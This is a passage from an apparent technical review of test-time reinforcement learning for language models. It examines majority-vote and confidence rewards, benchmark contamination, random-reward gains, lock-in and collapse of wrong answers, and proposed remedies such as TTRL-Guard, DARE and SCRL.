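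With true labels, the gradients of different questions had an average alignment of about 0.022 on Qwen3-4B-Base, counting questions where the majority was right. This means that each gradient has a part about 0.15 times its length in a common direction. In a batch of 256, these parts add up to 38 times the length of one gradient, while the unrelated parts add up to about 16 times. Wilson and colleagues then measured the alignment of the errors, meaning the differences between the majority-vote gradients and the true-label gradients. It was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about what a purely random reward produces, so the errors mostly cancel when the gradients are added and the common direction remains.

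They also tested the idea by deliberately corrupting true labels, using one fixed set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the expected update pointing the same way as the true-label update, with an estimated cosine of 1.01 (sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1). The cosine fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same fraction by marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. When they flipped 31% this way, the update pointed slightly away from the true-label direction. Majority voting gave 7.5% of the responses the wrong reward, and its update had a cosine of 0.997.

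If each reward of 0 or 1 has a chance ε of being flipped at random, the average update is multiplied by 1 − 2ε but keeps its direction. At ε = 0.3, each training step moves the model 40% as far on average, with added noise. Errors that follow a rule instead reinforce the same mistake on every question.

The labels also need to be fresh. Late in the run, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's responses with the untrained model's majority answers. These old labels were almost as accurate as new ones (33% correct, compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the useful part of the update, while new labels produced 98%. It therefore seems to matter a good deal that TTRL takes a new vote each time it returns to a question.

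### Surer answers and better answers

The same experiments give the clearest available measurement of how much the model learns and how much it only becomes more confident. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 29,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with true labels. They tested both versions on MATH-500, which hardly overlaps with the training set.

On the 134 hardest test problems, the untrained model's 64-way vote was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the vote was right on 13 of these, or about 20%, and wrong on 3 of the 68 it had previously got right. Drawing new samples without further training corrects a wrong majority only about 7% of the time. So the model came to prefer correct answers on some questions it had never trained on, without outside labels, which is more than sharpening question by question can do.

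It was still the smaller part of the improvement. The next table shows the percentage-point gains on all 500 problems after 20 steps.

| Training reward | Accuracy of single responses | Accuracy of a 64-way vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +23.7 | +2.6 |
| True labels | +26.2 | +9.9 |

The two rewards were almost equally good at getting the model to give its preferred answer on the first try, but true labels were nearly four times as good at changing that preferred answer to a correct one. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model with at most two runs per reward. Ten training steps earlier, the true-label lead was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

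It is also unclear how far the cancellation argument applies to TTRL as people usually run it. Wilson and colleagues used 256 different questions per step and stopped after 26 steps. They estimate that the common direction overtakes the question-specific parts at between 37 and 66 questions, depending on the model. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and TTRL returns to each one 80 times, so the same errors can recur. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to do badly when training revisits the same questions, or when many questions invite the same misconception. Even with fresh questions, the errors from successive steps built up slightly faster than a random walk would.

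Cancellation also doesn't show what the common direction contains. Under both rewards, a response gets 0 if the program can't extract an answer from it. In the true-label run, the share of such responses fell from a third at the first step to 16% by step 8, while the accuracy of the majority answer rose only from 34.4% to 34.8%. At least part of the common direction, then, is toward finishing the response and putting the answer where the program looks for it.

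### Learning to stop

Something similar happened in the original TTRL experiments, where Zuo and colleagues capped responses at 3,072 tokens. On the easiest level of MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses averaged 2,339 tokens before training and 624 afterwards. If the responses that finished were about 624 tokens long from the start, roughly 70% of all responses must have hit the cap to produce the earlier average. This rough estimate fits the scores. Before training, the model was right 25.9% of the time on the easiest problems and 36.3% on the middle level, which would be strange if mathematics was the main difficulty. On the hardest level, responses started shorter, at 1,751 tokens, and shrank less, to 985.

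A response cut off before it reaches an answer scores 0, however good its mathematics. It also can't match the pseudo-label, so TTRL trains the model to finish even when that label is wrong. Finishing more often is useful to anyone who wants an answer, but it isn't better reasoning, and a higher length limit or a better prompt might have achieved much of the same gain without changing the weights.

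*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the official chat template, which marks where a user's message begins and ends, sharply lowered Qwen2.5 models' scores before reinforcement learning. Without the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about the level that training with it eventually reached. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from the model getting used to the template.

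Results from Wu and colleagues make TTRL's starting score on MATH-500 look low. Zuo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 46.7 before TTRL and 83.4 after it, a gain of about 37 points. Wu and colleagues got 63.8 from the same model without TTRL, while showing it only the first 80% of each problem. Measured from 63.8, the gain would be about 20 points. The two starting scores aren't strictly comparable, because Wu and colleagues used greedy decoding and counted any continuation that contained the right answer.

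Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including several that used the model's own confidence as the reward. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained model than its developers or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than others had measured for the untrained model. Likely causes of the low baselines included the way answers were extracted, the sampling temperature, token limits and a lack of worked examples in the prompt.

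But they compared published numbers from different set-ups and didn't run the trained models through the better evaluation, which might have raised those models' scores too. So the comparison casts doubt on the claimed gains but doesn't show that they were zero.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that training can also raise scores by turning abstentions into confident answers. On a test that doesn't penalise mistakes, a model that always answers will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes declines.

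### Random rewards

The most awkward evidence comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness and still raised its MATH-500 score. The gains below, in percentage points, are from the paper's first version.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer in the required format | 13.8 |
| Random | 21.4 |
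| Wrong labels | 24.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| True labels | 29.1 |

Majority voting did almost as well as true labels, as the last two rows show. But random rewards achieved nearly three quarters of the gain from true labels, and majority voting beat random rewards by less than six points. For this model and this benchmark, a large rise after TTRL is very weak evidence that the model learned anything from the votes.

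Random rewards can improve a model even though their advantages average out to zero, which should leave plain policy-gradient training with no consistent direction. Shao and colleagues argued that the cause is clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability may move. With the usual band of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 gains nothing more from an update once it reaches 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which a probability can never reach. They argued that this imbalance favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to write Python code as part of their reasoning, without running it, and the share of such responses rose from 65% to more than 90% under random and other spurious rewards. The same rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

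### Remembered test questions

Wu and colleagues suggested a simpler reason for the difference between model families: Qwen2.5 had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked them to complete it. The figures are the percentages of problems the model completed word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
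| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem's text. It showed no such memorisation on the two newest benchmarks. The other three are the mathematics benchmarks that made TTRL known, and TTRL's best-known result used this model. Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in the later Qwen3 series.

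Contamination fits the sharpening explanation. If a model has already learned the right answer from contaminated training data but rambles or formats it badly, almost any training that makes its usual behaviour more regular will lead it to give that answer.

To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, each with five or ten steps of calculation, and trained on 700 at a time. Correct rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. Rewarding only wrong majority answers had helped on MATH-500, but on these problems it gave at most marginal and unstable gains. They did not try ordinary majority voting, in which some labels are right, so the experiment casts doubt on the benefit of wrong labels but doesn't directly test TTRL.

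Contamination probably doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found such gains in Llama and QwQ models too. It also calculated that the clipping effect is too weak to be a useful learning signal. It argues that clipping makes the model's output less varied, which sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. However, its experiments were mostly on MATH-500, and it notes that Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement from random rewards and sometimes a decline. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, though it notes that the original random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

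A newer experiment suggests that the starting model and the prompt both matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that the instruction brings out useful behaviours the model already has, which some of the random updates then happen to strengthen.

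The TTRL results for models with little sign of contamination therefore deserve the most weight. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced almost none of the test questions, yet its instruction-trained version gained 15 points on MATH-500 and nine on AMC. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.9 to 61.6 on MATH-500 and from 19.4 to 31.3 on AMC. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain gains of that size, although better formatting and greater consistency could account for a good part of them.

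*Majority Voting For Code Generation* offers a check outside mathematics by adapting TTRL to programming. The system runs each program on test inputs and votes by looking for agreement among the results. Training on these votes raised the accuracy of single attempts on tasks held out from training, but the researchers found no evidence that the model had improved beyond the starting model's performance ceiling.

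## When does a model settle on wrong answers or collapse?

Training on majority votes can move nearly all of a model's probability on a question to a wrong answer that further training no longer changes. This is called lock-in, and it is easy to miss because the average score may improve while it happens. Training can also cause collapse, in which real accuracy falls across many questions while the training reward stays high or rises. Collapse is obvious with an answer key, but most users of these methods don't have one.

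### How a correct minority answer disappears

Suppose a model initially gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. In a vote among 64 responses, the right answer wins about one time in six, and when it does, the update reinforces it. If training moves the shares to 60% and 20%, the right answer wins fewer than one in 10,000 such votes. The model still writes correct solutions, but GRPO gives them a negative advantage in almost every update, so their share keeps shrinking.

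In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on three models and tracked each question separately. They call the early period when the right answer can still recover the "correct-answer extinction window". For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer initially received about 58% of the votes on questions that ended worse or stayed wrong, but almost none by the last third of training. Questions that went wrong rarely recovered. The loss came sooner on harder benchmarks and was milder in stronger models.

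Across the three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, they report that 21.6% of questions got worse and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Llama, the weakest model, accounted for most of the decline. On MATH-500, 53.8% of questions got worse for Llama, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B had reliably answered about three quarters of the questions from the start.

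The Llama figure is hard to believe as it stands. The questions that got worse lost 63 percentage points of accuracy on average, which over 53.8% of the benchmark would lower the overall average by about 34 points. No other group improved on average except the newly solved questions, which were 0.2% of the total. Yet Lin and colleagues also report that Llama's pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 43.9 to 52.1. These numbers can't all describe the same responses, so either the per-question measure differs from ordinary accuracy or something is wrong with it. (In another place the paper puts the share that got worse at 60.2%.)

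The 0.7% also leaves out questions that went from sometimes right to always right. On hard test problems outside the training set, by contrast, Wilson and colleagues found that training corrected more wrong majorities than it created. Training repeatedly on the same questions may explain part of the difference. Correct minority answers do disappear under TTRL, but the claim that damaged questions outnumber learned ones by about 30 to 1 deserves little weight.

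### Watching the majority change

The flip rate is the fraction of questions whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next, so it can be measured without an answer key. On the AMC problems, Llama's flip rate rose sharply early in training, while the correct answer was still the majority answer on more than 31% of questions. The flip rate then fell as the majority answers settled, and pass@1 visibly dropped only after that. On MATH-500, 41.1% of Llama's responses were correct while the flip rate was high, and 3.3% were correct once it had fallen.

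A falling flip rate shows that the vote has settled, but not whether it settled on the right answer. Lin and colleagues try to get around this by recording whether a question was ever contested, and they treat a once-contested question that now has a dominant answer as high-risk. But a right answer can also become dominant after being contested, so this method can mark questions with right answers as high-risk too.

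Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, uses this record to change training in three ways. It shrinks the reward for a question while the majority answer keeps changing. Meanwhile, it gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, so that a strong minority doesn't disappear immediately. Later, it randomly skips some updates on the high-risk questions, up to a quarter of all questions per step. The table shows average pass@1 over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

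| Model | Untrained | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

TTRL-Guard gains between two and five points over plain TTRL. The paper's headline figure, a 54% relative improvement on AIME 2025, is a rise from 15.6 to 24.1 for one model, or between two and three questions out of 30. The method mainly prevents losses rather than creating new successes. On Llama, it cut the share of MATH-500 questions on which the model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%, while the reported ratios imply that only about four of the 500 questions went from unsolved to solved.

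TTRL-Guard also has little agreement among votes to use on the hardest questions. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started on AIME 2024, even the winning answer averaged only about 11 of 64 votes, less than a quarter (16). Lin and colleagues say that TTRL-Guard works best when the model starts with 30% to 70% accuracy. They also say that its settings may need tuning for each dataset, which is as hard without labels as tuning TTRL itself.

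### A race between two close answers

The flip rate detects lock-in as it happens. In November 2026, Hwang and colleagues derived the probability that the model settles on each answer, using only quantities that can be measured before training.

Their simplest case is a single question on which two answers lead and every answer has its own adjustable score. The starting gap is ζ₀ = log(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the leader and the runner-up. For a small gap and small training steps,

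P(runner-up takes over) ≈ 1 − Φ(ζ₀ / (σ̄ · √η))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and η is the effective step size. The constant σ̄ measures the total noise from the votes:

σ̄² = ∫ v(t) · e^(−2I(t)) dt

Here v(t) is the noise at time t, and e^(I(t)) is the factor by which a small early lead has grown by then. Because leads grow exponentially, the first few votes determine which answer the model settles on, and noise late in training has almost no effect.

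The simulation in which the runner-up won 30% of the time used ten options, eight responses per vote and a step size of 0.02. A 30% chance corresponds to a gap between the leader and the runner-up of about 0.52 times the noise scale. In similar eight-vote calculations in the paper, σ̄ is around 0.45. With that value, the leader would start only about 3% more likely than the runner-up, for example at 35% against 34%. Doubling the gap would cut the runner-up's chance of winning from 30% to about 15%, while quadrupling the step size instead would raise it to about 40%.

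If the leading answer started at 40% and the runner-up at 30%, the runner-up would have almost no chance of overtaking it at this step size. The runner-up would still win some votes, but each update changes the probabilities too little for occasional wins to add up to a lead. A smaller learning rate therefore doesn't protect against wrong answers, because it makes the answer that starts ahead more likely to stay ahead, whether or not it is right.

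The answer a model settles on usually takes the lead for good well before it dominates. Hwang and colleagues count a question as locked in when one answer reaches 95%. In nine out of ten of 4,000 simulated runs, the leading answer changed for the last time long before the typical run reached that point.

### How shared weights tilt the race

In a real network, the same weights produce every answer's score, so an update that lowers the score of option C also changes the scores of A and B. While A and B compete, the trailing options lose votes and their scores fall. If A's score depends more than B's on the weights that produce those options' scores, the same updates lower A's score too.

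Hwang and colleagues call this spillover. It adds a term B to the gap:

P(runner-up takes over) ≈ 1 − Φ((ζ₀ + B) / (σ̄ · √η))

B sums the spillover over the race, with later contributions discounted as before, and σ̄ now includes the noise that comes through the trailing answers. A negative B makes the runner-up more likely to win. In one of the paper's examples, two answers start at 40% each, a third starts at 20%, and B is about −0.083. With a step size of 0.01, the formula gives the favoured answer a 96% chance of winning despite the tie. The other answer would have to start about 9% more likely than the favoured one to make the race even.

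This effect is large in practice. Without the B term, the formula fitted real training runs only after the researchers multiplied the step size by a factor of 12 to 40.

### Predicting the winner before training

To test the theory, Hwang and colleagues used ten-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They chose 500 questions for each of three instruction-trained models: Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. On 113 of its questions, the smaller Qwen model ranked a wrong answer first and the correct answer second, so it would have improved if the second answer had overtaken the first.

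Before any training, they measured how changing each letter's score would affect the other letters through the trainable adapter weights. They then simulated each training run 2,000 times with those measurements held fixed, and recorded the predictions. Finally, they ran the real training, usually on one question at a time, until a letter reached 95%.

Hwang and colleagues scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened. Zero is perfect, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. On runs where the outcome was in some doubt, the simulation scored between 0.117 and 0.159 across the main single-question tests. Its scores were 0.057 to 0.084 lower than those of a statistical model that had the starting probabilities and was fitted to the actual outcomes. The formula with the B term did nearly as well as the full simulation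 wherever two answers stayed ahead of the rest. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since nobody adjusted the predictions to match the results. However, the predictions were better at ranking questions by risk than at giving exact probabilities, and Hwang and colleagues don't claim that they are well calibrated.

Some runs trained on sets of questions together, which is closer to how TTRL works. In sets of 64, a question's own update supplied only 8% of the total push on the gap between its two leading answers, and the other questions supplied the rest. The answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, close to the predicted 67%. It would have won 83% of the time if each question had trained alone, so training questions together makes the starting leader more likely to lose. In the sets that continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions changed its leader after an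 answer had won.

These results apply only to answers that are a single token from a fixed list. The method requires computing exactly how the weights affect each possible answer, which is feasible for ten letters. A competition answer such as 204 can follow many different chains of reasoning, and the set of possible answers isn't known beforehand. The theory also leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. Even where it works, it predicts which answer the model will settle on, not whether that answer is right. It could help a developer decide which questions are worth paying someone to label.

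### Accuracy that rises and then falls

If training on one question changes a model's answers to others, these effects may add up to something worse than a few wrong answers. He et al. tested for this by training for much longer than is usual in TTRL papers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards, using eight responses per question and 64 questions per step. At first, the model matched or beat the same model trained on true labels on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. The two models' scores then diverged. The majority-vote reward kept rising, but the rewards became less accurate and the model's scores fell on all three tests.

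Changing the training settings to prevent collapse had mixed results. Splitting each batch into tiny updates, so that most updates used responses from an older version of the policy, caused collapse within 20 steps. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Using more votes made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per question and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. A larger vote picks the current leading answer more consistently, so successive updates push the model harder in the same direction.

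Finally, He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and kept training. The model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems. They take this as a sign that the limit is fundamental, which fits their theorem on sharpening. The evidence is strong for the models and settings they tested, but a search over four settings can't rule out every fix.

### Why small question sets survive

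The original TTRL experiments did not fail this way, although they returned to each AIME question about 80 times. He et al. found that the number of different questions matters. They trained the same model on random subsets of the 17,000 problems, each for 600 steps of 32 questions, or 19,200 question visits.

| Different questions | Visits to each question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
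| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | about 2 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | about 1 | Collapse |

They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. The 32-question runs never collapsed and the 512-question runs always did. The threshold for this model is therefore somewhere between 128 and 512 questions, but they tested no sizes in between. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, and accuracy rose on both AMC and AIME 2024. The collapse on larger sets is surprising because more varied data usually makes training more stable.

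He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of questions leads to local memorisation. The model can become certain about 32 questions by adjusting a few specific responses, which leaves its general behaviour mostly unchanged. A large set requires so many adjustments that general behaviour shifts too. They base this on KL divergence, which was smaller after training on 32 questions than on 512.

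That measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. The model became almost unanimous on the 32 questions. If the reported divergence of 0.057 were for whole responses, the model must have given the answers it later settled on about 94% of the time before training, which is implausible for a small base model on hard problems. The figure is therefore probably an average per token, which could add up to a large change over a response of hundreds of tokens. It also comes from the training questions, so it doesn't directly show how much the model's behaviour changed elsewhere.

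### Questions that pull one another towards one answer

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, October 2026) offered a different account. In extreme cases of collapse, which Shafayat and colleagues had reported a year earlier, a model gives the same answer to every problem. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately can't explain this, because its most likely answer initially differs between questions.

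Ding's model has N questions, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The score zᵢ of question i is the log-odds of plus. It has one part that belongs to that question and another that all the questions share, such as a general bias towards plus. Leaving out random noise, one training step changes the score by

(η/N) · F(zᵢ) + η · λ² · (the average of F over all N questions)

F is the push that a majority vote gives a question. For votes among three responses, F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of plus. λ is the strength of the shared part. The first term makes the model more confident in the answer it already favours on each question. It shrinks as N grows, because training visits each question less often. The second term moves all the questions together and doesn't shrink, because every question contributes to it.

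If half the questions lean towards plus and half towards minus, their pushes cancel and the second term is zero. If noise in the votes then nudges every score slightly towards plus, the questions that lean to plus push harder in that direction, and those that lean to minus push back less. The average push is now towards plus, so the nudge grows. This continues as long as the questions are undecided, which with three votes means p is between 21% and 79%. Questions outside that range damp a shared nudge.

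The result depends on a race. If the questions make up their minds quickly, each keeps its own answer. If there are many questions, they stay undecided for longer, and the shared bias has time to grow until it overwhelms the minority. The critical number is roughly

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² · log[F* / F(a)])

where a is the starting log-odds of each question's favourite answer and F* is the largest value that F can take, about 0.096. The 2.6 comes from fitting simulations and depends weakly on the amount of noise. If λ is 0.1 and every question starts with 62% on its favourite, the formula gives a threshold of about 510 questions, and Ding's simulations put it at 536. Halving λ would roughly quadruple the threshold. Above it, the simulated reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is what one answer to everything earns when half the questions have that answer.

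Ding also trained a small Transformer to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. With an ordinary design, it collapsed more often as the number of questions grew. It never collapsed when Ding changed the design so that swapping the two groups always reversed the output, which made a general bias towards one answer impossible. Adding a shared bias back made the collapses return, and more bias caused more of them. This is the most convincing part of the paper because Ding changed the suspected cause directly and the frequency of collapse changed with it.

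The numerical predictions did much worse on this network. In 71% of cases, a simulation based on the network's initial state correctly predicted whether collapse was more likely than not, which is no better than always predicting collapse. Under the theory, one version should never have collapsed, but it did in 17 of 42 runs. Training changes how strongly the questions affect one another, and many of a network's answers can move together in more than one direction. When Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced overall, the network stopped giving every question the same answer, but it settled on an arbitrary rule and accuracy still fell to chance.

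In both explanations, small sets are safe because training on them does little to change the behaviour that all questions share. He and colleagues attribute the danger to the total amount of change, while Ding attributes it to the time that questions spend undecided. Training on 512 questions as 16 consecutive sets of 32 would help to distinguish the two explanations. If Ding is right, each set could settle before a shared bias grew, but if the total change matters, drift could accumulate across the 16 sets. Ding proposes training in small chunks but has not tested it.

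Ding's account has the clearer mechanism and is supported by a causal experiment, but only in a toy network. The best link to real language models comes from Hwang and colleagues' MMLU-Pro runs. In those runs, most of the push on each answer came from other questions, and training on shared sets changed how often each answer letter won almost as their simulation predicted. Mathematics problems don't share a short list of answers, so the common tendency there might be towards a particular number, a format or short answers.

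### How long a model lasts

Models differ greatly in how soon they collapse, and He et al. propose using this as a test. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy (the share of correct rewards) falls below 1%. Accuracy this low requires nearly every response to agree on a wrong answer, because the "lucky hit" normally keeps many rewards correct even when the label is wrong.

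With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps before collapsing. Those that lasted longer tended to gain more on AIME 2024 from ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels. The number of steps before collapse predicted those gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's single-try accuracy with its chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. Measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on true labels, so a developer could use it to choose a model before starting a full run.

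Two things weaken this result. The seven values fall into two clusters, one at 22 steps or fewer and one above 110, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between weak and strong starting models. The measure also needs true labels, although the paper says it doesn't. Training works without them, but finding the step at which the model collapses depends on reward accuracy, which the paper defines by comparing each reward with the correct one.

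### Larger models and unending streams

The largest language model in any of these experiments has eight billion parameters, and the evidence on size is mixed. In two comparisons within a model family, He and colleagues found that the larger model collapsed sooner. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and a three-billion-parameter OctoThinker model outlasted the eight-billion one by about 40 steps. They suggest that a larger model picks up errors in the reward faster. But Lin and colleagues found Qwen3-4B almost undamaged on MATH-500, using a version that had been trained further after the base model and could already solve most of the questions. A much larger model would start with more correct majorities and fewer undecided questions, which should help on either account of collapse. But it might also pick up its remaining errors faster, and we can't tell from models this small which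 effect would be stronger.

A stream of new questions is a different problem because it has no fixed N. The closest experiment is the run on 16,384 questions, in which the model saw most questions only once and still collapsed. Ding's equation also suggests collapse, because as N grows without limit, the term that lets each question settle on its own answer disappears and only the shared push remains. In the theory, no number of questions causes collapse if becoming surer about one question has a strong enough effect in making the model surer of its existing answers to others. Ding found this protection in some small networks, but training eroded it in several of them.

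The most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 64,000 question visits, and a busy service could receive that many questions in a day. The number may not apply to such a service, which might use a stronger model and smaller updates.

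## Can a better self-made reward prevent these failures?

Researchers call a reward intrinsic if it is computed purely from a model's outputs or probabilities. Voting is one way to produce such a reward, and researchers have proposed many more, partly to avoid the lock-in and collapse that voting can cause. Some measure the model's confidence instead of taking a vote. Others keep the vote but change how much each response gains or loses from it.

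### Rewarding confidence

Confidence rewards measure how sure the model was of each token in its response, so they don't need a final answer that a program can extract and compare. They can score 64 essays, for example, even though a program can't take a majority vote among them. Let πₜ(v) be the probability the model gives to token v at position t of a response, and let T be the response's length in tokens. He et al. compared four confidence rewards with majority voting.

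| Reward | Formula | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | π₁(y₁) · π₂(y₂) · … · π_T(y_T) | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) · Σₜ log πₜ(yₜ) | Repetition |
| Negative token entropy | (1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ πₜ(v) log πₜ(v) | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) · Σₜ D(U ‖ πₜ) | Slow decline |

U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform. All four rewards rise as the model becomes more confident in its next token. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each reward on the 17,000 problems from their collapse experiments, after tuning the settings for each reward separately.

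Sequence probability favours short answers because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. A ten-token response at 0.8 probability per token scores 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A 100-token response at 0.95 per token scores only about 0.006, even though each of its tokens is more probable. During training, the responses shrank until they were too short to be useful.

Averaging over the tokens removes this bias but creates a bias toward repetition. Suppose a 100-token response has an average log-probability of −0.2. If the model adds 300 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability close to 1, the average rises to about −0.05 even though the answer is no better. Token entropy has the same weakness, and with both rewards the model learned to pad its responses with repetition.

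Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, and neither collapsed within one pass through the problems. He et al. suggest that self-certainty sharpens the model less aggressively than raising probabilities directly, and that majority voting depends only on final answers, so padding earns no reward. Both still led to a decline, though a slower one, and the paper's theory predicts that all of these rewards sharpen what the model already favours.

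Voting also did better on smaller question sets. In their work on the reliability of pseudo-labels, Wang and colleagues tested RENT, which rewards low token entropy, on five models and six benchmarks. RENT collapsed in 11 of the 30 runs, compared with three for TTRL. In 12 of RENT's other 19 runs, the model ended up worse than before training. Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty, did better. Du, Huang and Li (2026) tested it on four models and five benchmarks in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. It usually improved the model a great deal, but it scored below TTRL in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

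### Giving losing answers part of the reward

A vote also throws information away. An answer with 20 of 64 votes gets the same reward of 0 as an answer with one vote, even though the first is much more likely to be right. The method proposed by Du and colleagues, DARE, instead gives each answer a reward that depends on its share of the responses and on how uncertain the model was while writing them:

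p̂(a) = [n(a) / u(a)] / (the sum of n/u over all answers)

Here n(a) is the number of responses that end in answer a, and u(a) is their average token entropy. DARE then adds a bonus for answers that are rare but confidently written:

b(a) = (1 − n(a)/M) · (1 − u(a))

M is the total number of responses, and a setting α between 0 and 1 controls the size of the bonus. Finally, DARE prunes answers whose p̂ falls below a threshold, because dozens of responses usually include some garbled ones.

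The earlier example of eight responses shows how much this changes. Four responses end in 12, two in the correct answer 15, one in 9 and one in 20. For the entropies, take 0.208 for the correct responses and 0.288 for the rest, which are the averages that Yan and colleagues measured for right and wrong responses on AIME 2024. Before the bonus and the pruning, the advantages are:

| Final answer | TTRL | DARE |
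|---|---|---|
| 12 | +1 | +0.86 |
| 15 (correct) | −1 | −0.14 |
| 9 and 20 | −1 | −1.58 |

The correct answer, 15, now loses much less, and the two stray answers, 9 and 20, lose more, but 12 is still the only answer that gains. A large enough bonus would give 15 a positive advantage too. However, the bonus mainly rewards rarity, so 9 and 20 would each get a slightly bigger one than 15 (0.62 against 0.59). DARE relies on the pruning to keep stray answers from benefiting.

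Du and colleagues trained each model separately on MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC and GPQA. Averaged over the five benchmarks, DARE beat TTRL by 2.6 points with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 2.0 with Qwen3-1.7B, 0.9 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.6 with Qwen3-4B. The abstract reports relative gains of 25.3% on AIME and 5.3% on AMC, but these come from two different models, and the AIME gain is a rise from 15.8 to 19.8, or about one question out of 30.

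The new reward alone scored just 0.7 to 0.9 points above TTRL on AIME and AMC. Most of DARE's advantage over TTRL appeared only when Du and colleagues added the bonus and the pruning. They call the new reward the dominant source of improvement, but they are comparing it with the untrained model, and plain voting achieves most of that improvement too.

### Refusing to name a winner

In March 2026 Yan and colleagues proposed SCRL, which uses a stricter rule that withholds the positive label when the vote is weak. This addresses a side effect of GRPO's stronger push for rarer outcomes. Each response with the winning answer gets an advantage of 0.58 if that answer received 48 of 64 votes, but 2.2 if it received only 11.

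Under SCRL, an answer gets a positive label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 64 votes, that means at least 24 votes and a lead of at least nine. An answer gets a negative label if it has fewer than eight votes and its responses have at least average entropy. The reward is the vote share for a positively labelled answer, the vote share minus 0.125 for a negatively labelled one, and 0 for the rest. An extra term with a weight of 0.1 favours low entropy in every response.

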